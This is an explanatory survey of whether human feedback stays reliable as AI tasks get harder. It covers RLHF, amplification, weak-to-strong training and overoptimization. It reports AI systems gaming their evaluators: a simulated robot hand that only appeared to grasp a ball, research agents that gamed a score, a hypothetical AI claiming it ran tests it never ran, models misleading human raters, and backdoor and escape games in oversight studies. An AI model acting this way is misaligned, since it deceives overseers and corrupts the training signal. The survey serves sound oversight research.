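# Human feedback on harder AI tasks: whether judging gets harder or easier, and whether AI help improves it

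## How human feedback trains AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. A human rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the system more likely to give the kinds of answers raters prefer. The method suits goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as explaining something clearly or giving tactful advice, and it helped turn text-predicting language models into usable assistants. The quality of the training also depends on the quality of the judging, because a rater who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one still has to pick one, and that choice counts as much as any other.

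AI systems now produce programs and proofs that would take skilled people days to write, and researchers disagree about whether raters can still judge such work well. They also disagree about how much AI assistance would help. AI assistance here means anything an AI system gives a rater to use in judging, such as a critique or a piece of evidence.

### From a choice to a training signal

An ordinary reinforcement learning system learns from a reward that its environment supplies, such as points in a game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) replaced that reward with a person's judgments. The person watched pairs of short clips of the system's behavior and chose the better clip in each pair, which required no understanding of the learning algorithm. With language models, people compare written answers instead of clips.

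People can't read every answer that an AI produces in training, so developers use the choices to build a stand-in for the rater. This is the reward model: a second AI model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis for reward models. Each output has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Reward models take the strength to be the exponential of the score, which lets the score be any number, positive or negative. If A scores a and B scores b, then

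P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, which is a prediction that about 73 in 100 raters would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so an unlikely choice moves the scores more than a likely one. This method is logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The data record only which answer the rater chose, and the calculation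 has no term for whether that answer was correct.

The next stage trains the AI itself. The AI produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the AI toward the kinds of answer that score well. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) includes in its summary of the method a penalty that keeps the AI close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. The penalty is useful because raters compared only certain answers, and their comparisons don't determine how the reward model should score answers unlike those. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the AI directly on the compared pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, but the raters' choices play the same part.

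Even with careful raters, the formula also can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because it gives each answer a single score. Such cycles arise fairly easily, since some people care most about brevity and others about detail or tone, and the fitted scores are then a compromise.

### What makes a task hard to judge

Answers can be hard to judge for quite different reasons. One is that the rater lacks expertise. For example, a patient given two well-written explanations of the same blood test, one of them wrong, may be unable to tell which one even with plenty of time, because that takes medical training.

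A tenant who has ten minutes to sign a sixty-page lease may be able to understand every sentence in it but still miss the clause about repairs on page 41. The tenant would find the clause with an evening to read the lease, so the problem is a lack of time.

Raters with enough skill and time can also miss a flaw because it is hidden from them, just as a mechanic with a whole afternoon to inspect a used car can miss crash damage under new paint. For example, an AI system may report that it ran all the tests and they passed when it never ran them. A rater who has only the report cannot discover this.

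A doctor could judge the blood test, and someone with a free evening could judge the lease, but neither expertise nor time would help with the car, because someone has to scratch the paint. So a form of AI assistance that works well for one sort of difficulty may do nothing for another, and a result such as "raters did better with help" means little until it's clear whether they lacked expertise, time or access to the evidence. Real tasks often combine all three difficulties. A long program in an unfamiliar language is too technical and too long for most raters, and part of what it does may be invisible in the material they are shown. An AI trained on approval can also drift toward flaws its raters don't notice, even if it never set out to hide them.

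### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

Raters make mistakes on easy tasks too, because they are tired, misread a line, or click the wrong button. These mistakes are random, so they mostly cancel out when several people judge the same item.

Suppose five raters vote on which of two answers is right, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least three raters are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 0.259, and for all five it is 0.6⁵, or 0.078. In total, the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 25 such raters the figure is about 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

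Now let each rater be right only 40% of the time. The same sum for five raters comes to about 32%, and for 101 raters to about 2%. More votes now make the result *worse*. (The Marquis de Condorcet worked out both halves of this for juries in 1785.)

People can do worse than chance if they share a mistake. A fluent, confident wrong answer may persuade most raters, and a handbook that emphasizes thoroughness may lead them all to favor the longer answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence in a wrong answer, and that instructions and time pressure shape their judgments. Because influences like these affect the whole pool of raters, hiring more of them doesn't help. An overall average may not reveal the problem, since raters can be right on 80% of all items and still be wrong most of the time on one type of item.

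The journalist Joseph Cox (2026) describes a real case of harmless, or nearly harmless, bad rating in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. A contractor who had rated outputs for several AI companies admitted to choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst answer, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. A simple calculation mostly supports this. With 100 raters, 90 of them conscientious and right 80% of the time, the right answer still wins comfortably. It gets 77% of the votes on average if the other ten choose at random, and 74% if those ten are just as perceptive but always vote for the answer they think is worse.

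The greater danger is probably that the same contractors use AI in their work. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and the employers' rules that Cox saw bar them from doing so. Some used it anyway, and several lost their jobs. If a hundred raters paste the same question into the same chatbot, their votes are close to being one vote, and they all repeat the chatbot's mistakes.

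RLHF can amplify a majority's mistake. If 60% of raters prefer a certain wrong answer to the right one, the best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41 in favor of the wrong answer. Another million comparisons would only make that estimate more precise. In the ideal case, where training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for deviating from the reference model. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. An AI that previously gave the two answers equally often would then give the wrong one about 98% of the time.

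The 98% is only an illustration, because real training stops short of that optimum and a real reward model has to serve many requests at once. By the same calculation, though, if 60% of raters prefer the right answer, the AI ends up giving it 98% of the time. RLHF can therefore work even with quite sloppy raters, as long as they favor the right answer overall. The worry about harder tasks is largely that most raters may prefer a wrong one.

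### Measuring raters when the answer is hard to know

Measuring raters' biases requires someone who knows the right answers, and few people know them when the task is hard.

Studies usually ask experts for reference labels, the answers they treat as correct. A rater's accuracy is the share of items on which the rater's verdict matches the label. Expert labels are expensive, and experts make mistakes and disagree with one another. If two specialists agree on only 80% of items, a rater who matches one of them on 80% may be about as good as the specialists, and the disagreements on the other 20% are weak evidence about the rater's skill.

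Another way is to choose tasks whose answers already exist and hide those answers from the rater, such as exam questions with a key or programming problems with tests that the rater can't run. Christiano and colleagues used the same idea to check their trained systems. They could measure performance against the true reward when they knew it, but when no such reward existed, they could only look at the behavior and describe how well it matched what people wanted. However, someone has already solved any task that has an answer key, so these tasks may not resemble the ones that raters will face next.

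Researchers can also plant a bug or a false step in a piece of work and count how many raters find it. This works even when nobody could certify the whole piece as correct, because the researchers only need to know about the error they planted. However, a planted bug may be cruder than the mistakes a capable AI makes on its own, and raters who know they are in a study about finding errors probably look harder than usual.

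Raters' accuracy can mislead on its own, so it helps to also measure their false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they accept as right. For example, two groups of raters might each judge the same 100 answers, half of them wrong. The first group accepts 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The second is stricter and accepts 30 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Both groups judge 75 answers correctly, so both have an accuracy of 75%, but the first has a false positive rate of 40% and the second has one of 10%. This difference matters a great deal for training, because the AI learns to repeat the wrong answers that raters accept. The gap between accuracy and the false positive rate tends to grow as AI improves. When 90 answers in 100 are right, a rater who approves everything without reading it has an accuracy of 90% and a false positive rate of 100%.

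### Where people still rate in 2026

Human raters now supply only part of the feedback used in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ordinary annotators, experts, AI feedback and task verifiers as sources of preference labels. A task verifier is an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, or software that confirms each step of a proof. An AI grader reads an output and scores it, often against written criteria.

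People are still part of the process, though. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model in September, the company hires workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behavior). Preference selection is the comparison of outputs described above, so that method is still in use on a model near the frontier.

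Hundreds of contractors work on an OpenAI program that *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes from internal documents. A contractor reads a real ChatGPT user's request, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. The instructions ask for accurate help in a warm and natural style, and the program aims partly to make ChatGPT flatter users less. These are mostly matters of tone and intent, for which no automatic test exists. But contractors also judge accuracy, and there they can face all the difficulties of the patient and the tenant.

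People also contribute before there are any outputs to rate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions experienced professionals who helped create data on real knowledge work, alongside synthetic data from the company's earlier models. It gives no figure for the human share. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the reasons the model is better aligned than its predecessor. Automated grading still depends on human judgment. People decide what an automatic test should test, and they have to check whether an AI grader's verdicts are any good, which requires judging the outputs together with the verdicts.

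There are two competing predictions about what will happen as tasks get harder. One is that human judgments will become less reliable, so training will increasingly reward work that only looks right to the people checking it. The other is that human judgments will stay good enough to train on, because judging will remain easier than doing the work and AI assistance with judging will improve as the AI does.

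## Why judging might get harder or easier

### The case for harder

The argument that judging will get harder has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will do more and more work that their raters couldn't have done themselves.
2. Raters will miss some of the flaws in that work.
3. Training rewards whatever raters approve, including work with flaws they missed.

Conclusion: training will push AI systems toward work whose flaws raters miss.

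The third premise just describes RLHF, and the second is hard to dispute, since raters miss flaws in easy work too. The main question is what share of the approved work is flawed, which can change even if the raters stay the same.

Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a task, an AI gets 10 right, 85 wrong in ways that raters notice, and 5 wrong in ways they don't. Raters approve 15 attempts, and a third of those are wrong. On a harder task, the AI gets only 1 attempt right, 94 wrong in ways that raters notice, and 5 wrong in ways they don't. Now raters approve 6 attempts, and 5 of those are wrong, even though the raters are no worse at their job and still approve only about 5% of the wrong attempts. If the AI instead gets 90 of 100 attempts right, even mediocre raters have few flaws to miss. So this argument holds only if tasks get harder faster than AI gets better at doing them properly.

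The worry has changed since 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues called it "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They worried mostly that people who could judge the work well wouldn't have time to do it often enough. Someone who spent a few hours inspecting an office could tell whether a robot had cleaned it well, but nobody can do that after every training attempt. The robot therefore has to learn from signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

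Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* focuses more on expertise. A language model may have absorbed more medicine than the people who rate its health advice, and it's unclear how those people could train it to use that knowledge instead of repeating what sounds right to them. Cotra proposed studying this while experts could still check the results. Non-experts would train or judge a model with whatever help researchers could devise, and researchers would then compare the outcome with what experts wanted. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

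The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, published by the research group FAR.AI, gives a harder example, a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments, where the people giving feedback understand neither the science nor its implications. If no expert understands them either, sandwiching isn't possible, because it needs experts to check the non-experts' judgments.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, compares training against a weak judge to practicing Go against a weak opponent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which Reed dates to June 29, 2026, Irving said that a Go program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon learns bad habits and then loses horribly to a strong player. Irving, a decent amateur, has noticed the same effect in his own play after too many games against beginners. The analogy supports the third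 premise, because the program gets better at exactly what its training rewards. But games against a stronger opponent can reveal a Go program's weaknesses, and there may be no such opponent for a task that nobody can judge well.

### The case for easier

The argument that judging could get easier rests on the hope that checking work stays easier than doing it, on splitting big tasks into smaller ones, and on AI help that keeps improving. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) combined the last two in iterated amplification, a method they proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network.

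In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. The assistant then trains on the team's answers. Because the team can do slightly more than the assistant alone, the assistant improves, which makes the next team better.

One of the paper's examples is a hundred-page design document and the question of what the largest risks are in building the design. Suppose that the document describes a flood-pumping station in ten chapters of ten pages, and that the person can take in only one page, or ten short answers, at a time. Training could then go like this:

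1. The assistant starts out useless, so the person works alone. The person reads single pages and writes down what could go wrong with the part each page describes. The assistant trains on these answers until it can handle a page by itself.
2. The person gets a question about a whole chapter and asks the assistant about each of its ten pages. From the ten replies the person writes one answer about the chapter. After training on many such answers, the assistant can handle a chapter in one go.
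3. The person gets the question about the whole document, asks the assistant about each of the ten chapters, and combines those replies. The assistant trains on the result.

The assistant can now answer a question about a document that the person never read in full. Another round would cover a thousand pages, and one more ten thousand, with the person still reading only ten short answers at a time. If everything goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, the final assistant approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. In practice, the rounds would merge into one continuous process, and a second AI model would learn to imitate how the person asks questions and combines the answers, so the person would only need to do a sample of this work.

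Their experiments used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. The assistant learned these almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

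That result is encouraging for training, since errors could have compounded as the assistant learned from answers it had helped to write. It is little evidence about human raters, because the experiments replaced the person with a hand-written program that could always split the question. The paper says the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split interesting real tasks.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, applies a similar recursion to judging, called recursive reward modeling. The assisted person rates the AI's output and a reward model learns from the ratings, whereas in amplification as tested, the assisted person writes answers for the AI to imitate. Leike and colleagues imagined an AI that writes a fantasy novel, with helper AIs that summarize the plot or check the prose for a rater who can't read every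 draft.

For the pumping station, the AI would draft the design and the rater would have to judge it. One helper might recalculate the loads on the walls, and another might look for pages that contradict each other. Developers would train the helpers on ratings too, so each helper's work has to be easier to judge than the design. The second helper's work is easier to judge because it reports two page numbers and the rater can read those pages. The load calculations might be too hard for the rater to check, in which case the first helper would need helpers of its own.

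Both schemes can fail in the pumping station even if everyone is careful. Suppose page 12 puts the backup pump on the main circuit, and page 87 has the main circuit shut off when the flood alarm sounds. Neither fact looks like a problem by itself, so ten good chapter summaries might not mention either one, and the person reading them wouldn't learn that the backup pump stops in a flood. Somebody has to think to ask what the backup pump depends on. A person who understands pumping stations would probably ask, but the method was supposed to help people who don't understand the whole design.

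Small errors also add up. If the assistant is right about each page 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all hundred pages right only about 37% of the time. Most of the errors won't matter much, and the rater can ask about important points in several ways, but this helps less if the assistant makes the same mistake every time. An assistant based on the same model as the AI that wrote the design may also miss the same problems, so a better assistant isn't necessarily an independent check.

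### Is checking really easier than producing?

Checking an answer is certainly easier than finding one for some problems. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check in seconds that 83 × 97 is 8,051. A sudoku also takes much longer to solve than to check. Failures can be just as easy to confirm. If someone reports that a program crashes on an empty file, the rater can run it on an empty file.

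Confirming that a program has *no* bugs is much harder. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Programmers therefore reason about the code, and they can make mistakes. Software can check a formal proof that a program is correct, but only if someone has stated precisely what "correct" means. Checking can even be harder than producing. It's easy to write a program that is sure to stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

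Some work can't be judged by inspection because its value depends on what happens later. Christiano and colleagues give the example of economic policy. People could judge a policy by watching the economy for several years, but that is far too slow for training. Research plans pose a further problem because a rater has to decide which of two plans is better. A laboratory that picks one of two five-year plans will learn how that plan turned out, but not whether the other would have been better.

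In December 2022 two researchers published opposite views on whether judging work is generally easier than doing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that it is in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike's examples ranged from formal problems to sports, consumer products, ordinary jobs and academic research. Fans can tell who won a match they could never have played in, and reviewing a paper takes much less time than writing one. The claim mattered a great deal to Leike's plan, which was for AI systems to do alignment research and people to judge the results.

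John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Wentworth often used the example that year of a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air from the front and leave good reviews. They have no reason to think about the warm air coming in under the door, so it doesn't affect their ratings.

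Leike and Wentworth could both be right. Leike's examples are mainly about how much effort judging takes, while Wentworth's is about what people miss with ordinary effort. A peer reviewer can spend five hours on a paper that took a year and still miss a fabricated table. Leike's point may be enough for ordinary RLHF, since even sloppy raters can favor the better answer overall. Wentworth's matters more when one hidden flaw can ruin the work, or when training has already removed most of the flaws people notice.

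The air conditioner example also suggests how AI assistance could help. Once someone tells the buyer about the incoming air, the buyer can use a thermometer at the far end of the room to see how much it matters. The buyer could already have done this check but didn't know to do it. An AI critic that names a specific flaw can therefore make a judgment much easier. A critic that reports nothing helps the rater less, because an empty report is reassuring only if the critic usually finds flaws of this kind. Irving warns that an AI may be much better at finding evidence for a false claim than at finding what's wrong with it, a problem first seen in debates between people.

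### Putting numbers on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight holds up as the overseen AI pulls ahead. They had AI models play four games. In each, one side played the overseer (the "Guard") and the other tried to get something past it (the "Houdini"). From the results they gave every model two ratings per game, one for each role, on the Elo scale that chess uses:

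P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

On this scale, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 1 game in 11.

They then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They expected game skill to be flat for models too weak to play, to rise with general ability, and to level off once models played as well as the game allowed. A simple counting game followed this pattern. In the four oversight games they mostly saw straight lines, whose slopes measured how much skill in each role rose with general ability.

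| Game | The overseer's job | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success when the opponent is 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden malfunction in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

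The 400-point gap in the last column is a gap in *general* ability, and how much it changes skill at a game depends on the game. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

Debate had the highest success rate, but its 51.7% is close to no oversight, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins, so 10% there may reflect some real skill. More encouragingly, on the main set of debate questions, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters were no better at beating them, so a developer could improve the outcome by improving the judge. The same pattern appeared on two other question sets, but on a fourth, neither side gained much from being stronger.

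In Backdoor Code, skill at writing backdoors rose steeply with general ability, while skill at catching them hardly rose. This is weaker support for the pessimists than it seems, because the steep rise reflects stronger models getting better at making backdoors work, with no sign that they got better at hiding them. A backdoor counted only if the program still passed its ordinary tests and also failed on an input chosen by the backdoor's author. Stronger models met these two conditions more often, but among the backdoors that met them, those by stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer.

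The estimates already include the best use of what Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees the next. This approach is a more formal version of the hope that the assistant will improve along with the system it helps to judge.

Suppose that in some game the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally able, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the overseer has no advantage left and wins 50% of the time. If an intermediate model is added halfway between them, each overseer faces an opponent 200 points more able and wins 76% of the time. Both have to win, so the chance of success is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. With three steps it falls to about 56%, because each step is safer but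 there are more chances to fail. In a game that favors the opponent even at equal ability, the calculations suggest that a single step, with no intermediate models, is best.

These results bear on human feedback only indirectly. Every overseer was an AI model. The opponents were instructed to be deceptive, whereas an AI trained on raters' approval might develop flaws without being told to. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and the escapes in Wargames were role-play, with another AI model deciding who had won. The nested estimates multiply the steps as if they were independent, but a mistake in overseeing one model could easily undermine the next step. The measure of general ability is also based partly on what people like to read, as the paper acknowledges.

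Still, the slopes are probably more useful than the percentages. They suggest that whether judging gets harder as AI improves may depend on the task, even among four fairly simple games.

### Training on judgments that are only partly right

Feedback may not have to be right, although everything above assumes it does. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI questioned that assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A strong model has already learned a great deal from its earlier training, so imperfect labels might be enough to show which task people want done. The model could then do the task better than the person or model that supplied the labels.

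For example, a weak teacher might label statements as true or false and get 70% of them right. If its mistakes are random, no simple rule reproduces them, and a strong model that can already partly distinguish true statements from false ones may learn to label them correctly. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the teacher always believes confident statements, then the rule "label as the teacher would" fits the labels better than the truth does, and a strong model can learn that rule too.

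The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model with correct labels 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 possible points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the best possible score.

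Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks labeled by a model about as capable as GPT-2. Adding a training term that let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. But on predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, which is what a reward model does, ordinary training on the weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. They also pointed out that a future AI might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated the small model's errors.

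Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported a much higher PGR. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four promising earlier methods on a pair of small open models, and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing findings and code on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took about 800 hours combined and cost around $18,000.

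The Claude researchers' best method carried over well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well to coding, with 0.47. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training setup, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may be because it used a simple scoring method and tried only one idea. It also notes that the Claude researchers tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they had.

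The PGR of 0.97 is an impressive research result, but it isn't evidence that weak human feedback is nearly good enough. The Claude researchers could send each idea to a server and get back its PGR, which can only be computed with the correct answers. Those answers therefore guided the search for a way to train without them. Someone overseeing an AI on work that nobody can check couldn't get such scores. The method might transfer from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but the mixed results on coding and at production scale suggest that transfer isn't guaranteed.

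Some of the Claude researchers also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that one. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but ran the code instead and read off the result. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from coming up with ideas to evaluating them, which would be a problem for any approach that relies on checking being the easier task.

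### How far researchers expect better judging to carry

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the hard version of the oversight problem hadn't arrived yet. He wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reading the record of their work, and that AI help was useful only because some records were long. On this view, good oversight of current models is weak evidence about oversight of later ones. People can still find out what went wrong with current models and fix it, but if an AI is smarter than its overseers, they may have no reliable way to find out.

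Hubinger therefore wants methods of amplifying human oversight that can keep improving without correct answers to guide them. He also considers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, important. He argues that a more capable model can be better at acting well during a test, but it's less clear that it can be better at not thinking about the test. Interpretability would then give overseers evidence that doesn't depend on judging the model's work.

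Irving also expects a sharp change, which he calls a "phase shift", when AI work goes beyond what people can understand. He told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies' mix of character training, AI-assisted oversight and close monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He said of current oversight methods, "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale."

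Irving's doubt is partly about generalization, which weak-to-strong training relies on. He remembers a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that had learned not to be racist when answering factual questions. After some training on poetry, it wrote racist poems. More capable models probably generalize better, and Irving accepts that they may, but he thinks the companies rely too much on generalization. He recalls having much the same disagreement in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

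Irving is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic. When the two debated in August 2026, they began by taking turns stating beliefs, and the listener raised a hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), and Irving held his hand high. Irving thinks the problem is unsolved but worth a large research effort, and Resolution is backing several approaches, including mathematical theory, in the hope that a few succeed.

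Paul Christiano co-wrote both the early work on learning from human preferences and the amplification paper. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), in the introduction to a November interview titled *Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure) will help for the next few model generations. According to Patel's summary, no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve.

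A few generations may not take long. In the interview, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down.

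## When feedback made wrong answers more convincing

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They used the method of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which people compare short video clips of a system's behavior. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be grasping the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of a system tricking its evaluators.

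The raters weren't necessarily careless. On a flat screen, a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. But someone first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding the ball and know that the raters were misjudging depth. With a wrong answer to a hard question, it may not be clear what would help raters see the error.

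### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

Training samples many behaviors and reinforces the ones that score well, including some that score well only because the judge is wrong about them. The robot hand could therefore end up in front of the camera without any concept of a rater.

Suppose an AI writes several answers to a question and a judge picks the best. On average, one answer in 100 has a flaw that makes the judge prefer it to every sound answer. If the judge picks from 4 answers, the chance of picking a flawed one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. That chance rises to 63% with 100 answers and 99% with 500, even though the judge is equally good each time.

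*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) reports that AI judges of grade-school math were easy to exploit with reinforcement learning, and that the answers that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this kind of search can go before it makes answers worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized an AI's answers against a smaller model's scores. Because the gold model could score any answer cheaply, they could track "true" quality throughout the optimization.

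They tried reinforcement learning and also best-of-n, in which the AI writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the AI's answers have moved from its initial ones. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization then reduces it.

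For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration gives these gains:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

In this example, the best of 22,000 answers is worse than the best of 10. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving. The curve for reinforcement learning turns down more gradually and peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

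Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the damage. Collecting new ratings during training should help too, because the reward model can then learn about the new kinds of answers the AI is giving. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, training in k rounds with new ratings each time should add a gain of βd log k, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from 10 to 20.

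Later work has mostly confirmed these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), AI models were trained against reward models that score each step of a solution. The trained models got near-perfect scores, but their accuracy stagnated.

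Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for how much the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimization adds nothing and risks making the answers worse. More data helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the achievable gain rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. In their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, a plain log M curve fitted almost as well in several cases, so the slow growth is better established than the square root.

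Aouad and colleagues also randomly flipped about a third of the labels, and the same pattern held. This is what we would expect if random rating mistakes mostly cancel out.

In all these gold-model experiments, though, the gold model's labels define what counts as good, so the smaller reward model can misjudge what the gold model prefers, but the labels themselves can't be wrong. The people watching the robot hand did make a mistake, and more comparisons from the same camera angle would have repeated it. Gao and colleagues name the absence of such mistakes as the main limitation of their study, with the robot hand as an example. Testing whether training also exploits people's mistakes requires an experiment with people.

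### Testing it on human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with about 150 hours of human judging. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the AI chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and people without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, the AI wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

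The AI models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, both small open models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first learned to imitate example answers, then trained with reinforcement learning.

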